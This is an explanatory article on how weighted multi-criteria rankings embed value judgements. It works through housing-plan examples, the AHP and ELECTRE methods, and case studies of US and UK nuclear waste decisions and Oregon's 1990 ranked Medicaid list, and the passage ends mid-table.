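# Whose Criteria Count When AI Ranks Options for Political Decision Bodies

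## How a tool turns options into a ranking

Committees, boards and cabinets often have to choose between options that are good in different ways, and software increasingly scores and ranks those options before the members meet. The software may be a spreadsheet that multiplies and adds figures an analyst typed in, a program that matches donor organs to patients, or a language model, which has learned from large amounts of text to answer questions in prose. Any such ranking depends on how much each benefit counts against the others, such as how many extra people housed make up for a million in lost savings, or how far a cheap plan may favour one region. A minister, an analyst or a programmer may set these weights, or they may arise by accident from a model's training, and the people responsible for the decision cannot always see or change them.

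Multi-criteria decision analysis (MCDA), the field that studies such rankings, offers methods for comparing options on several criteria, often with explicit weights. An option is a course of action being compared. A criterion is something people judge the options on, such as cost, deaths avoided or regional balance. A score is a number for how well an option does on one criterion, and a rating scale is the rule that turns a raw fact, such as a distance in miles, into a score. A weight is a number that sets how much a gain on one criterion counts against a loss on another. The decision body is the group that makes the public decision together.

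### The weighted sum

Most tools with explicit weights combine these numbers in the same way:

V(a) = w₁v₁(a) + w₂v₂(a) + … + wₙvₙ(a) = Σ wᵢvᵢ(a)

Here vᵢ(a) is the score of option a on criterion i, and wᵢ is the weight of that criterion. The weights usually add up to 1. The tool multiplies each score by its weight, adds the products, and lists the options from the highest total to the lowest.

Suppose a cabinet has three housing plans before it and agrees on these scores, from 0 to 100:

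| Plan | Savings | People housed | Regional balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 30 | 40 |
| B | 40 | 90 | 50 |
| C | 60 | 60 | 90 |

Plan A is cheap but houses few people. Plan B houses many people but saves little money. Plan C falls between them on both criteria but spreads its homes well across the country. Three ministers now assign weights to the criteria.

| Weights for savings, people housed, regional balance | A | B | C |
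|---|---|---|---|
| Finance minister: 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 | **67** | 56 | 63 |
| Housing minister: 0.2, 0.7, 0.1 | 43 | **76** | 63 |
| Regions minister: 0.3, 0.3, 0.4 | 52 | 59 | **72** |

The finance minister's total for plan A, for instance, is 0.6 × 90 + 0.3 × 30 + 0.1 × 40 = 67. All three ministers accept every score in the first table and calculate their totals correctly, yet each can truthfully tell the cabinet that the analysis favours a different plan.

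Sensitivity analysis, which means changing weights or scores to see whether the ranking changes, can show exactly how far apart the ministers have to be before this happens. If the weight on regional balance stays at 0.1 and the weight on savings is s, the weight on people housed is 0.9 − s. Plan A then totals 31 + 60s and plan B totals 86 − 50s. Plan C always totals 63, because it scores the same on savings as on people housed. Plan B leads when s is below 0.46, plan C leads from there up to about 0.53, and plan A leads above that. A cabinet that would never give savings more than 0.4 doesn't need to agree on the precise figure. If it hesitates between 0.45 and 0.55, any of the three plans could come first, which a single printed ranking would not show.

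Changing the weights also changes the winner in an official example. *Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases* (2024), published by the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero for British officials, illustrates the method with four imaginary options. Option A initially ranks first with 85 points, against 78.5 for option C. When the analyst raises one criterion's weight from 50 to 60 per cent and lowers two others by five percentage points each, option C wins by 83 to 82.5.

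### Why a weight needs a scale

Weights express priorities only in combination with the scales they are applied to. With weights of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, housing plan C wins with 63 points, against 61 each for plans A and B. If an analyst then redraws the savings scale so that the worst plan on the list scores 0 and the best scores 100, plan A's savings score rises from 90 to 100, while plan B's falls from 40 to 0 and plan C's from 60 to 40. The plans and weights have not changed, but plan A now wins with 66 points, against 53 for C and 41 for B.

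On the old scale 50 points separated plan A's savings from plan B's, and a weight of 0.5 made that gap worth 25 points in the total. The new scale stretches the gap to 100 points, and the same weight makes it worth 50. Savings count for twice as much as before, though any minister reading the weights would think that nothing had changed. To undo the damage the analyst has to halve the weight on savings to 0.25 and leave the other two alone. Plan C then leads again, by the same two points. (The weights no longer add up to 1, but that has no effect on the order.)

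*Uses and misuses of multicriteria decision analysis (MCDA) in environmental decision making* (2008) notes that any ranking based on weighted averages depends on the choice of scoring scales, even when the weights stay constant. So a question such as "how important is cost?" has no usable answer until someone specifies how much cost is being compared with how much of something else. The usable answer is a value tradeoff, which the decision analyst Keeney (2002) defined in *Common Mistakes in Making Value Trade-Offs* as the gain on one objective that makes up for a given loss on another. He also listed twelve common mistakes in stating these tradeoffs.

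Swing weighting is the usual remedy. The analyst scales each criterion so that the worst option on the list scores 0 and the best scores 100, then asks people to weigh the swings from worst to best instead of the criteria in the abstract. In the housing case, the ministers would imagine a plan with the worst level of each criterion: plan B's savings, plan A's number of people housed and plan A's regional balance. They would then choose one criterion to raise to its best level on the list. If they chose savings, that swing would get 100. They might judge the swing in people housed, from plan A's level to plan B's, to be worth 80 per cent as much, and the swing in regional balance 40 per cent. Dividing 100, 80 and 40 by their sum gives weights of about 0.45, 0.36 and 0.18, and plan C comes first with 54.5 points, ahead of A with 45.5 and B with 40.

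An important criterion can get a low weight if the options barely differ on it. The Department for Energy Security and Net Zero gives the example of a family buying a car. Safety matters a great deal to them, but if every car on the list is about equally safe, it should get a low weight. Officials may not weight criteria by importance alone. The department says such "simple scoring and weighting" breaches the Green Book, the British Treasury's manual for appraising public spending.

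*Benefits of global scaling in multicriteria decision analysis* points out that scales running from the worst to the best option on the list tend to amplify small differences. Swing weighting therefore works only if people actually reduce a criterion's weight when its range is small. The scales also change when the list does. Adding a fourth housing plan that saves nothing, for example, widens the swing in savings, which then needs a new weight. Where options arrive one after another, the Department for Communities and Local Government's *Multi-criteria analysis* (2009), a manual for British officials, suggests fixed scales, with 0 for the lowest acceptable level and 100 for the highest feasible one.

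The weighted sum also works only if people can score an option on each criterion without knowing its scores on the others, a condition analysts call mutual preference independence. In the manual's example, most diners can rank the main courses without looking at the wine list, but few can rank the wines before choosing a main course. Ministers might likewise care about regional balance only once a plan houses enough people for the regions to notice. A weighted sum would then misstate their preferences, because it would give plan A its points for balance however few people the plan houses.

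### Where the methods came from

The theory behind the weighted sum grew out of work on choice under uncertainty by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, and by Leonard Savage, in the 1940s and 1950s. Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa turned it into a working procedure in their book *Decisions with Multiple Objectives* (1976). Their approach, multiattribute utility theory, represents a person's preferences by a utility function, which gives every possible outcome a number. The average of those numbers over everything that might happen then guides the choice. Keeney's *Preference Models of Environmental Impact* (1976) explained why the average must be of utilities rather than raw quantities such as the number of fish killed. If one policy is certain to kill half the fish in a stream and another has an equal chance of killing all or none, the expected loss is the same, but most people would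 choose the certain loss over the gamble.

The utility function reduces to a weighted sum only under certain conditions. Under weaker conditions, it may take a multiplicative form instead, 1 + ku = Π(1 + kkᵢuᵢ), where uᵢ is the utility on one criterion, kᵢ is a scaling constant, and k measures how far good results on different criteria reinforce or replace one another. In practice, analysts mostly use the weighted sum, which more people can follow.

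Keeney also made a distinction that matters for any machine adviser, between an impact model, which predicts what each option will do, and a preference model, which rates how desirable the predicted results are. Most environmental modelling of the time stopped at the predictions and left decision makers to weigh them in their heads. Keeney wanted the preference model written down too, and based on the views of the people concerned. *Multiattribute Utility Analysis* (Keeney, 1975) describes an early trial in which he worked out the preferences of the nurse who ordered blood for a hospital in Cambridge, Massachusetts. She had to weigh shortages against blood that passed its legal lifetime unused, and he reports that the questioning went smoothly although she had no scientific training. Larger cases were harder. A doctoral student named Gros, studying where to put nuclear power stations on the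 New England coast, built separate utility functions for environmentalists, power companies, regulators and local groups, but he got them from individuals who knew each group's interests rather than from the groups themselves.

Thomas Saaty's analytic hierarchy process (AHP), from the 1970s, made the questions easier. It derives weights from people's comparisons of criteria two at a time. For each pair, people say how much more important one criterion is than the other, on a scale from 1 (equally important) to 9 (extremely more important). The Department for Communities and Local Government works through a small example, given here with the housing criteria as labels:

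| | Savings | People housed | Regional balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Savings | 1 | 5 | 9 |
| People housed | 1/5 | 1 | 3 |
| Regional balance | 1/9 | 1/3 | 1 |

Each number compares the criterion at the left of its row with the one at the top of its column, and each number in the lower half is the reciprocal of its counterpart in the upper half. Saaty computed the weights as the matrix's principal eigenvector, but a shortcut gives nearly the same result. The shortcut is to multiply the three numbers in each row, take the cube root of the product, and divide that root by the sum of all three roots. The roots are 3.557, 0.843 and 0.333, so the weights are 0.751, 0.178 and 0.070.

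People find these comparisons easy to make, and they give more answers than are needed to set the weights, so an analyst can check the answers against each other. The example fails this check. If savings are five times as important as people housed, and people housed are three times as important as regional balance, then savings should be fifteen times as important as regional balance, but the scale stops at 9. The department also reports a deeper complaint that people weigh the criteria before anyone has fixed the measurement scales. They say that savings matter five times as much as people housed without knowing what amount of savings is being compared with what number of people.

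The longest dispute over AHP is about rank reversal, in which adding an option changes the order of the existing ones. Belton and Gear reported it in 1983. The original form of AHP converts the scores on each criterion into shares of their total. For the housing plans, with weights of 0.45, 0.45 and 0.10, this puts plan B first with 0.348, followed by plan C with 0.342 and plan A with 0.310. If somebody adds a fourth plan identical to plan B, plan C takes the lead with 0.257, while plan B and its twin have 0.250 each. The twin raises the total for people housed, plan B's strongest criterion, by half, but raises the total for savings by only about a fifth, so each point for people housed loses more of its value. This is again a problem of weights and scales. *Explaining and Rectifying AHP Reversals* (2004) proposes fixing it by tying the weights to the way the scores become shares.

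Saaty accepted that ranks can reverse but denied that this was always a fault. In *Addressing with Brevity Criticisms of the Analytic Hierarchy Process*, Saaty, Vargas and Whitaker (2009) borrow a story about a woman who finds two hats she likes in a small town's only shop and leans towards the first. When the clerk finds another hat exactly like it, she may well buy the other design to avoid meeting someone wearing the same hat. The copy has changed her choice, and the change is sensible. For decisions where uniqueness doesn't matter, Saaty and colleagues recommend an "ideal mode", which measures options against the best one on each criterion rather than as shares of a total. They write that all software known to be in use offers this mode. With it, plan B keeps its lead over plan C, by 0.706 to 0.700, however many copies of plan B are added.

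The hat story shows that a reversal can be reasonable, but it has little bearing on a cabinet, because a second copy of plan B takes no homes away from the people plan B would house. If ministers valued rarity, one might expect them to list it as a criterion. Saaty and colleagues reply that such a criterion would make each option's score depend on what else is on the list, which breaks the independence that other methods assume. That is a fair point about the theory, but it does not help a minister whose favourite plan has just lost because somebody submitted a copy of it, so anyone who receives an AHP ranking has good reason to ask which mode produced it. The dispute continues, and Kazibudzki (2022) set out to question Belton and Gear's evidence in *The AHP Phenomenon of Rank Reversal Demystified*.

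In France, Bernard Roy and colleagues had been developing another approach since the mid-1960s. Their outranking methods compare options in pairs, and one option outranks another if there are enough arguments that it is at least as good and no overwhelming reason to reject that claim. ELECTRE I, which Roy published in 1968, turns both conditions into numbers. The concordance index is the sum of the weights of the criteria on which the first option does at least as well as the second. To compute the discordance index, the analyst takes the first option's shortfall on each criterion where it does worse, divides it by the widest gap between any two options on that criterion, and keeps the largest ratio.

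With weights of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, plan C has a concordance of 0.5 and a discordance of 0.6 against plan A. Against plan B, its concordance is 0.6 and its discordance is 0.5. If the analyst requires a concordance of at least 0.5 and a discordance below 0.7, plan C outranks both rivals. If the analyst requires a concordance of at least 0.55 and a discordance below 0.55, plan C outranks only plan B, and plans A and C become incomparable because neither outranks the other. A weighted sum cannot give that result because it always produces an order or a tie. The Department for Communities and Local Government rightly objects that the thresholds are rather arbitrary. It grants that outranking reflects political reality, because an option that does very badly on a single criterion tends to provoke the people who would bear the loss.

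The British government settled on the weighted sum. It commissioned its manual in 2000, reissued it in 2009 and replaced it in 2024 with shorter guidance. The new guidance keeps MCDA for narrowing a long list of options but requires cost-benefit or cost-effectiveness analysis for the short list. Elsewhere, MCDA has mostly remained optional. Danielson (2009), in *Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis for Complex Public Decisions*, notes that laws often require cost-benefit analysis but seldom require MCDA, with Italian public works among the few exceptions. He suspects that politics is part of the reason, since explicit tradeoffs can expose a politician who favours a project for unstated reasons.

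### Where values enter

Value judgements enter a ranking at five points:

- the options that somebody puts on the list
- the criteria
- the rating scales
- the weights
- the rule of aggregation, which combines the scores into a result

Arguments about rankings tend to concentrate on the weights, but each of the others can decide the winner.

The first step is to list the options, because a tool can recommend only what someone has put on the list. The Department for Communities and Local Government teaches its method with the example of a family choosing a toaster. The family starts with six models recommended by a consumer magazine. The father adds a seventh because it toasts evenly, although the magazine had left it out for its many drawbacks. The seventh wins with 70 points, nine more than the runner-up. The department also advises analysts to include the option of keeping the current arrangement,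 which a list of new proposals can easily omit.

The choice of criteria can also rule out an option. Without regional balance in the housing table, plan C cannot come first under any weights, because plan A or plan B will always beat its 60 points. Such omissions seem to be common. Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2008) cite research in which firms often judged their strategic options on too few criteria. The opposite error is to count one concern twice under two names, which doubles its weight. Cost can also be handled in different ways. The housing example treats savings as one of three criteria, whereas the Government Analysis Function's *An Introductory Guide to Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis (MCDA)* keeps cost out of the weighting and has officials compare it with the total benefit afterwards.

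Choosing the shape of a rating scale involves judgement, as does choosing its endpoints. The light version of the method in the 2024 guidance assumes a straight-line relationship between facts and scores, so the ten-thousandth home adds as many points as the first. A minister who thinks the first few thousand homes relieve the worst hardship would want a curve that rises steeply and then flattens. This choice looks technical, and analysts will often make it without asking anyone.

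The Department for Communities and Local Government mentions experts, ministers, senior officials, public opinion and the people affected by the decision as possible sources of the weights. It calls the choice among them "ultimately political" and asks only that analysts address it openly. In its own procedure, everyone in a workshop writes down a weight and those with extreme figures explain them. A smaller group, usually the decision maker or the most senior participants, then makes the final decision on the number.

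The rule for combining scores gets the least attention. A weighted sum lets a high score on one criterion make up for a low score on another. A tool can instead raise each score to the power of its weight and multiply the results, which penalizes low scores more heavily. With the finance minister's weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, plan A beats plan C by 67 to 63 under the weighted sum, but plan C wins by 62.5 to 59.7 under multiplication. A cabinet that judged each plan by its worst score would also choose plan C, without using weights.

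### Tools without written weights

When a tool's weights are written down, a decision body can dispute them. The Scottish Government's *LHEES* guidance, on assessing local strategies for heat and energy efficiency, gives carbon emissions and fuel poverty a weight of 0.3 each and five other criteria 0.08 each. A councillor who thinks resilience deserves more than 0.08 knows which number to challenge, and anyone with the scores can work out how a different weight would affect the ranking.

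A language model that ranks three housing plans on request has no such table. It returns an order, usually with reasons in prose, which may mention savings and regional balance without specifying how much of one is worth how much of the other. The ranking still implies some weighting. The Department for Communities and Local Government observes that "nearly all decisions imply some form of weighting system", though perhaps an inconsistent one. Implicit weights are value tradeoffs that nobody wrote down but that an observer can infer from a system's choices. A single choice reveals little about them. Choosing plan C might reflect weights of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4 or of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, and an observer would have to change the scores and repeat the question many times to tell which. The members could ask the model for its weights, but the figures it gives may not be the ones that produced the ranking.

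With either kind of tool, the people who receive the ranking may also trust it too much. Automation bias means following a machine's advice despite evidence that the advice is wrong. For example, a minister might know that plan A's savings figure contains an error but vote for plan A anyway because the tool ranked it first.

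## Nuclear waste decisions in the United States (1986) and the United Kingdom (2006)

In the 1980s the United States had to choose where to bury its most radioactive waste, and twenty years later the United Kingdom had to decide whether to bury its own. In both countries the people preparing the decision used a weighted sum to score the options and published the weights. The US Secretary of Energy then recommended three sites for further study, including the one that had come last in his department's ranking.

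### Five American sites

The Nuclear Waste Policy Act of 1982 required the Secretary of Energy to nominate at least five sites for the country's first underground repository and to recommend three of them to the President for "characterization", in which engineers would sink shafts to the depth of the planned repository and test the rock. The government would later build at only one of the three. The U.S. Department of Energy (1986) expected characterization to cost more than $500 million per site. Merkhofer and Keeney (1987), in *Multiattribute Utility Analysis of Alternative Sites for the Disposal of Nuclear Waste*, put the cost at up to $1 billion.

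Three of the nominated sites were in salt: Richton Dome in Mississippi, Deaf Smith County in Texas and Davis Canyon in Utah. Yucca Mountain in Nevada is made of tuff, a rock formed from volcanic ash, and the Hanford site in Washington State lies on basalt, which is cooled lava.

The department's first comparison of the sites, in December 1984, combined rankings by three simple methods and went badly. The public sent in more than 20,000 comments on the draft reports, many of them about these methods. The Board on Radioactive Waste Management, part of the National Academy of Sciences, called the comparison "unsatisfactory, inadequate, undocumented, and biased". The department started again with multiattribute utility analysis, the method of Keeney and Raiffa, and asked the same board to review the work. The new analysis had six steps:

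1. Managers helped to set the objectives, and specialists devised a measure for each.
2. Specialists listed events that could release waste after the repository closed, such as the movement of a large fault, and estimated how likely each was.
3. Specialists estimated how each site would do on every measure.
4. Managers stated their value tradeoffs.
5. Analysts combined the estimates and tradeoffs into one number for each site.
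6. Analysts ran sensitivity analyses on both the estimates and the tradeoffs.

The specialists used fourteen measures for the roughly 80 years before closure. Eight were numbers of deaths among workers and the public, from radiation and other causes, at the repository and in transport. Four were grades of harm to views, archaeological remains, wildlife and local communities, and two were costs. For the 100,000 years after closure, the specialists estimated how much radioactive material would escape.

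Six panels of specialists supplied the estimates, and four senior managers from the department's waste office supplied the tradeoffs. The reasoning in the U.S. Department of Energy's *Overview of the Decision-Aiding Methodology* was that weights are value judgements, which differ from person to person, and so belong to the people who make policy. The department kept the two groups apart. The managers did not see the specialists' formal estimates and the specialists did not know the tradeoffs, so neither group could easily adjust its numbers to favour a site. (People running the waste programme would still have had a fair idea of which sites were expensive.)

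The managers judged one worker's death to be as bad as $1 million of extra cost, and one death among the public as bad as $4 million. To avoid the worst level of harm to local communities they would have paid $500 million, or $10,000 a head in an area of 50,000 people. Their figures for the worst harm to views, wildlife and archaeological remains were $100 million, $30 million and $20 million. The analysts put these tradeoffs into a formula for the period before closure:

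u = 121 − (1/200) Σ KᵢCᵢ

Here Cᵢ is the amount of harm on measure i, which may be a number of deaths, a percentage of the worst level or a sum in millions of dollars. Kᵢ is the managers' price for one unit of that harm, in millions of dollars, and the two constants only place the result on a scale from 0 to 100. Because every term is in dollars, the sum works as a single bill for each site. For instance, the specialists expected 5.3 members of the public to die from causes other than radiation while waste was on its way to Richton Dome, which added 5.3 × 4 = $21.2 million to that site's bill. The full bills, in millions of dollars, were as follows:

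| Site | Deaths | Environment and local communities | Costs | Total | Utility (0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yucca Mountain | 83 | 71 | 8,900 | 9,054 | 75.7 |
| Richton Dome | 64 | 139 | 9,970 | 10,173 | 70.1 |
| Deaf Smith | 74 | 119 | 10,620 | 10,813 | 66.9 |
| Davis Canyon | 80 | 220 | 11,640 | 11,940 | 61.3 |
| Hanford | 120 | 23 | 14,350 | 14,492 | 48.5 |

Cost determined the ranking of the sites. The most expensive site cost $5,450 million more than the cheapest, while all the other measures together separated the sites by at most $158 million. Hanford came last by a wide margin but would have come first if costs had been excluded. Weiner and Quiggle, in *Analysis of the MUA Decision Methodology for HLW Repository Siting*, attribute the department's result to construction costs in particular.

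This was awkward because the department's siting guidelines put cost in the least important group of considerations before closure. The department argued that an order of importance does not let a tiny difference in safety outweigh a huge difference in cost. This is a good argument, and swing weighting rests on the same idea. The department also explained why the five remaining sites differed so much more in cost than in anything else. In earlier rounds, it had screened out places that looked bad for safety or the environment but had not screened for cost.

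The ranking of the five sites was also hard to change. It stayed the same when the analysts multiplied the dollar value of a death by 25, to $100 million for a member of the public. The figures in the table imply that Richton Dome would have overtaken Yucca Mountain only if the managers had given deaths about 60 times as much weight. Hanford would have reached third place only if they had given harm to the environment and local communities about 38 times as much weight.

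Hanford still ranked last when the analysts included the period after closure, however they divided the weight between the periods before and after it. The specialists expected all five sites to hold the waste extremely well after closure, with utilities between 99.76 and 99.99, but Hanford's was the lowest. On the central estimates, the order of the other four changed only if one death after closure counted for more than 350 deaths before it. Yucca Mountain's lead was less secure on pessimistic estimates of leakage, under which it fell out of the top three once a death after closure counted for about two before it.

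### The recommendation of Hanford

In May 1986 the Secretary recommended Yucca Mountain, Deaf Smith and Hanford, which had ranked first, third and fifth. He passed over Richton Dome, which had ranked second.

The U.S. Department of Energy had already set out a defence in the foreword to the analysis, where it compared the decision to choosing a portfolio and pointed out that the three best individual sites need not make the best set of three. This is right in principle. The government meant to build at only one site, so the other two were backups in case problems were found underground, and two sites in the same rock might share a flaw. Hanford's high cost would matter only if the government ended up building there. Under the siting guidelines, the department also had to consider variety in rock types and groundwater settings before it settled on a final order.

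But variety explains only part of the choice. If salt counts as one type of rock, every set with three types has to include Yucca Mountain, the only site in tuff, and Hanford, the only site in basalt. The ranking could then affect only the choice of salt site, and the highest-ranked salt site was Richton Dome, not Deaf Smith. The specialists also had more confidence in the salt sites than in the other two, which makes a flaw common to all salt less of a worry. The managers had valued the worst damage to a view at $100 million but put no value on having a third type of rock, so a reader could not use the analysis to check whether variety justified including Hanford.

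Leaving out cost explains the choice better. If every site had cost the same, the top three would have been Yucca Mountain, Deaf Smith and Hanford, the three the Secretary recommended. This holds as long as the period after closure gets no more than about 57 per cent of the weight. At that weight, one death after closure counts for about five before it. The department reported this result and, citing the low priority of cost in its guidelines, advised careful consideration of the rankings. Whatever the Secretary's reasons were, ignoring cost replaces the managers' tradeoffs, which had counted every dollar of cost in full. Hanford was the worst of the five sites on deaths alone, but ignoring cost keeps the criteria on which it did well, its mild effects on the landscape and local communities.

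Weiner and Quiggle tested how much the ranking of sites depended on whose values were used. They asked 15 students at an environmental college in Washington State about tradeoffs and applied the answers to the department's ratings of the sites. Three of the students described themselves as anti-nuclear. For the period before closure, Richton Dome came first with 71.3, followed by Deaf Smith with 70.3, Yucca Mountain with 68.0, Hanford with 57.7 and Davis Canyon with 55.8. Cost had much less influence than it had with the managers. The sample was tiny, with only three students judging each measure, but the results support Weiner and Quiggle's view that the ranking depends strongly on who supplies the values. Where public input is part of the process, they wanted those values to come from a representative group of the public or of interested parties. Still, the students' top three sites were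 the same as the managers', in a different order, and did not include Hanford.

The Academy's board submitted its review in April 1986, before the recommendation. It was generally satisfied with how the department had applied the method, but it expected costs to have "a major, if not controlling, effect" on the ranking for the period before closure. It therefore thought the method more useful for showing which factors mattered than for making the decision. This gave the department a respectable reason not to follow the ranking mechanically, but the review did not endorse the three sites, because the board based its comments about cost on the department's results for a single site.

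In 1987 Congress amended the act and limited characterization to Yucca Mountain, which made the ranking moot. The managers' tradeoffs had also put Yucca Mountain first, but political feasibility was apparently the only criterion for the new law, which according to Weiner and Quiggle was not based on methodical analysis.

### The British committee

In 1997 the British government rejected a proposed underground laboratory at Sellafield, a nuclear site in north-west England, and was left with no long-term plan for its more radioactive waste. In 2003 it appointed the Committee on Radioactive Waste Management (CoRWM) to recommend one that would protect people and inspire public confidence. The main choice was between storing the waste for up to 300 years, after which someone would have to decide again, and burying it deep underground for good. Some variants fell in between, such as "phased" disposal,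 in which a repository would stay open for a long period after the waste went in so that later generations could take it out.

According to CoRWM's *Managing our radioactive waste safely* (2006), specialists scored 14 options separately for each type of waste, from 1 to 9 on 27 criteria grouped under 11 headings. The committee then published the scores and invited comments. Nuclear Engineering International, a trade magazine, reported that nearly 200 experts had advised the committee.

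The committee wanted the weights to reflect what the public cared about, so it held four citizens' panels of 12 to 16 people each. Around the country, 568 groups worked through a discussion guide. In Bedfordshire, 1,305 school students took part. Organizations gave their views at a national forum and at eight meetings near nuclear sites. The committee's members set the weights themselves rather than averaging the answers. They did this in March 2006, at a public meeting in Brighton, using swing weighting.

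The members also tested other sets of weights that reflected the views of different groups. The severest test was based on the views of environmental organizations. The two sets, in per cent, were as follows:

| Criterion | Committee | Environmental groups' case |
|---|---|---|
| Public safety in the first 300 years | 23.3 | 15.6 |
| Security against theft and attack | 23.3 | 15.6 |
| Burden on future generations | 16.0 | 10.7 |
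| Flexibility | 16.0 | 15.6 |
| Worker safety | 7.7 | 5.2 |
| Environment | 7.1 | 15.6 |
| Ease of implementation | 4.0 | 10.7 |
| Amenity (noise, traffic, views, land) | 1.7 | 10.7 |
| Jobs and the local economy | 0.9 | 0.6 |

The committee described its weights as largely consistent with many of the views it had heard, but there were differences. For example, the groups that used the discussion guide put the environment first, while the committee put it sixth. This may be partly because the groups had named the criteria they considered most important, without using swing weighting.

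For high-level waste, the most radioactive kind, phased disposal ranked first, ordinary geological disposal ranked a close second, and every form of deep disposal ranked above every form of storage. This was mainly because the specialists thought disposal would leave less of a burden on future generations and keep the public safer if institutions broke down and nobody looked after the stores.

Disposal stayed ahead of storage in most of the tests. It did so when the members halved the weight on future burdens, and when they combined the highest cost estimates for disposal with the lowest for storage. For storage to win, they would have had to give flexibility about 35 per cent of the weight instead of 16. In the environmental groups' case, the members also lowered some of the scores for disposal, because these groups doubted that burying waste would relieve later generations of the problem.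 Ordinary disposal still came first, but underground stores at existing sites were extremely close behind. The result was weakest for uranium, where slightly different weights on burden and flexibility would have put a central underground store first.

### A second ranking by discussion

A few weeks later the members reassessed the options, this time judging each one as a whole. They stated their provisional preferences, discussed their reasons and then compared the outcome with the first ranking. A large majority again favoured some form of deep disposal for most types of waste. Some members preferred deep boreholes for plutonium and spent fuel because the material would be hard to steal, although boreholes had scored well below the other forms of deep disposal. Flexibility sometimes counted for much more in the discussion than its 16 per cent weight suggested.

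The comparison also turned up a problem with the winning option, phased disposal. It had come first because the specialists assumed that people could retrieve the waste and so gave it a high score for flexibility. Most members thought that nobody ever would retrieve it. With a low flexibility score, ordinary disposal would rank first instead. Some members considered an open repository a needless burden on later generations, while others pointed out that phased disposal had won majority support from the citizens' panels and other public groups. The members couldn't agree, so they put the question to the public in the last round of consultation. The committee's final report, in July 2006, recommended geological disposal, with secure storage in the meantime and sites only in communities willing to take part.

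The two rankings agreed on the main point, but this is weaker support than it may seem, because the same people took part in both and had seen the first results before they began the second ranking.

CoRWM also acknowledged that its weighted comparison left out two of the eleven headings. The committee examined cost separately because the estimates were very uncertain, and public safety beyond 300 years separately because storage would have ended by then. A reader who saw only the ranking could therefore easily miss that it excluded the period in which a repository might leak, which is the source of many doubts about burying waste.

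The scores for future burden were also open to dispute. They rested on the assumption that disposal relieves later generations of work and risk, but at least one member thought a failed repository could leave them worse off. That disagreement was partly about values, but it had entered the analysis as a specialist's score, so changing the weights alone would not have tested it. Fewer environmental groups attended the scoring workshops than the committee had hoped, especially the workshop on safety, and the committee accepted that this may have made the specialists look more united. An independent evaluator concluded that the analysis was valid and useful despite its limitations.

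CoRWM's *Why Geological Disposal?* (2018) still presented deep disposal as the best option and retraced the committee's work from 2003 to 2006 to explain why. After a consultation in 2011, the UK government confirmed that it would also use MCDA to assess possible sites, with new weights still to be developed.

### Who set the weights and who saw them

In the American case, four officials gave their tradeoffs in interviews with analysts. The Academy's board received a nearly complete draft of the analysis in March 1986, but the published version is dated May, the month of the Secretary's recommendation, so other people had little chance to argue for different tradeoffs before he chose. The British committee set its weights in front of an audience, four months before its final report and after thousands of people had given their views. However, it lacked a safeguard the Americans had, because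 the specialists' scores were already public when the members met in Brighton. A member could therefore have worked out which weights would help a favoured option.

Neither body treated its ranking as binding. The American department had announced in advance that the analysis would not be the sole basis for the decision, and it explained the final choice in a separate report to the President. That report drew on the variety of rock types and on other information the Secretary considered important. The six steps did not require him to state which of the managers' tradeoffs he rejected, or how much he would give up for variety. The British procedure required members to compare the ranking with their own preferences and discuss any mismatch. As a result, the report that contains the ranking, with phased disposal first, also records the members' doubts about that option, the score they disputed,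 and the effect of changing it.

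## Oregon's ranked list of medical treatments, 1990 to 1994

In 1989 Oregon planned to rank nearly every medical treatment and use the ranking to determine what the state paid for. The plan was stricter than the nuclear waste rankings, which politicians could set aside, because legislators could not reorder the list.

Two years earlier the legislature had stopped paying for organ transplants under Medicaid, the state-run and partly federally funded health plan for poor people. Coby Howard, a seven-year-old with leukaemia who needed a bone marrow transplant, died amid much publicity. *The Oregon Health Plan* (Bodenheimer, 1997) traces the ranked list to John Kitzhaber, an emergency doctor who was president of the state senate. Kitzhaber wanted Medicaid to cover everyone below the federal poverty line, only 57 per cent of whom qualified. He planned to save money by dropping the least effective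 treatments instead of removing people from the plan.

The legislature required a Health Services Commission of five doctors, a public health nurse, a social worker and four consumers to rank services "from the most important to the least important". The commission's list had 709 pairs of conditions and treatments, such as appendicitis and removal of the appendix. Actuaries then priced the list, and the legislature decided how many pairs to fund, starting from the top. In 1991 it chose to fund the first 587.

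The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which advised Congress, examined the list in 1992. In *Support for SB1508, banning Quality Adjusted Life Years in the Prioritized List*, Terdal (2024), a health consumer advocate, gave Oregon legislators the OTA's report and the federal government's letters about the plan.

### The formula of 1990

The commission's first list, in May 1990, ranked the pairs by this ratio, with the lowest at the top:

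C / (NB × D)

C is the cost of the treatment, D is the number of years its benefit lasts, and NB is the net benefit, the average gain in quality of life on a scale from 0 (death) to 1 (perfect health). The ratio is therefore the cost of one quality-adjusted life year, which is a year in perfect health or an equivalent, longer time in worse health.

Costs came mostly from Medicaid records, but the net benefit combined judgements by practitioners and the public. About 50 panels of doctors and other practitioners estimated how likely a typical patient was, with and without treatment, to be dead, in perfect health or in one of up to three states in between after five years. They took only 4 or 5 per cent of these estimates from published research. The values placed on the states came from a telephone survey of 1,001 Oregonians, who rated six physical or social limitations and 23 symptoms from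 0, "as bad as death", to 100, good health. For each limitation or symptom, the commission averaged how far the ratings fell below the best state and subtracted that average from 1.

OTA worked through the example of surgery for chronic inflammation of the middle ear:

| State after five years | Quality of life | Chance if untreated | Chance if treated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect health | 1 | 0.50 | 0.91 |
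| Trouble thinking or remembering, limited recreation | 0.571 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| Ear pain or trouble hearing | 0.783 | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| Death | 0 | 0.15 | 0.01 |

Multiplying the probability of each outcome by its quality of life and adding the results gives 0.721 without surgery and 0.962 with it, a net benefit of 0.241. The operation cost $1,500 and its benefit lasted 69 years, so the cost per quality-adjusted life year was $1,500 / (0.241 × 69), or about $90. This result depends heavily on the doctors' surprisingly high estimate that 15 per cent of untreated patients would die. If they had estimated 1 per cent and assumed perfect health for the other 14 per cent, the cost would have been $215.

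### Teeth and appendixes

The physician David Hadorn published the comparisons that made the 1990 list notorious in *Setting Health Care Priorities in Oregon* (1991):

| Treatment | Cost | Net benefit | Years | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capping a tooth | $38 | 0.08 | 4 | 371 |
| Surgery for ectopic pregnancy | $4,015 | 0.71 | 48 | 372 |
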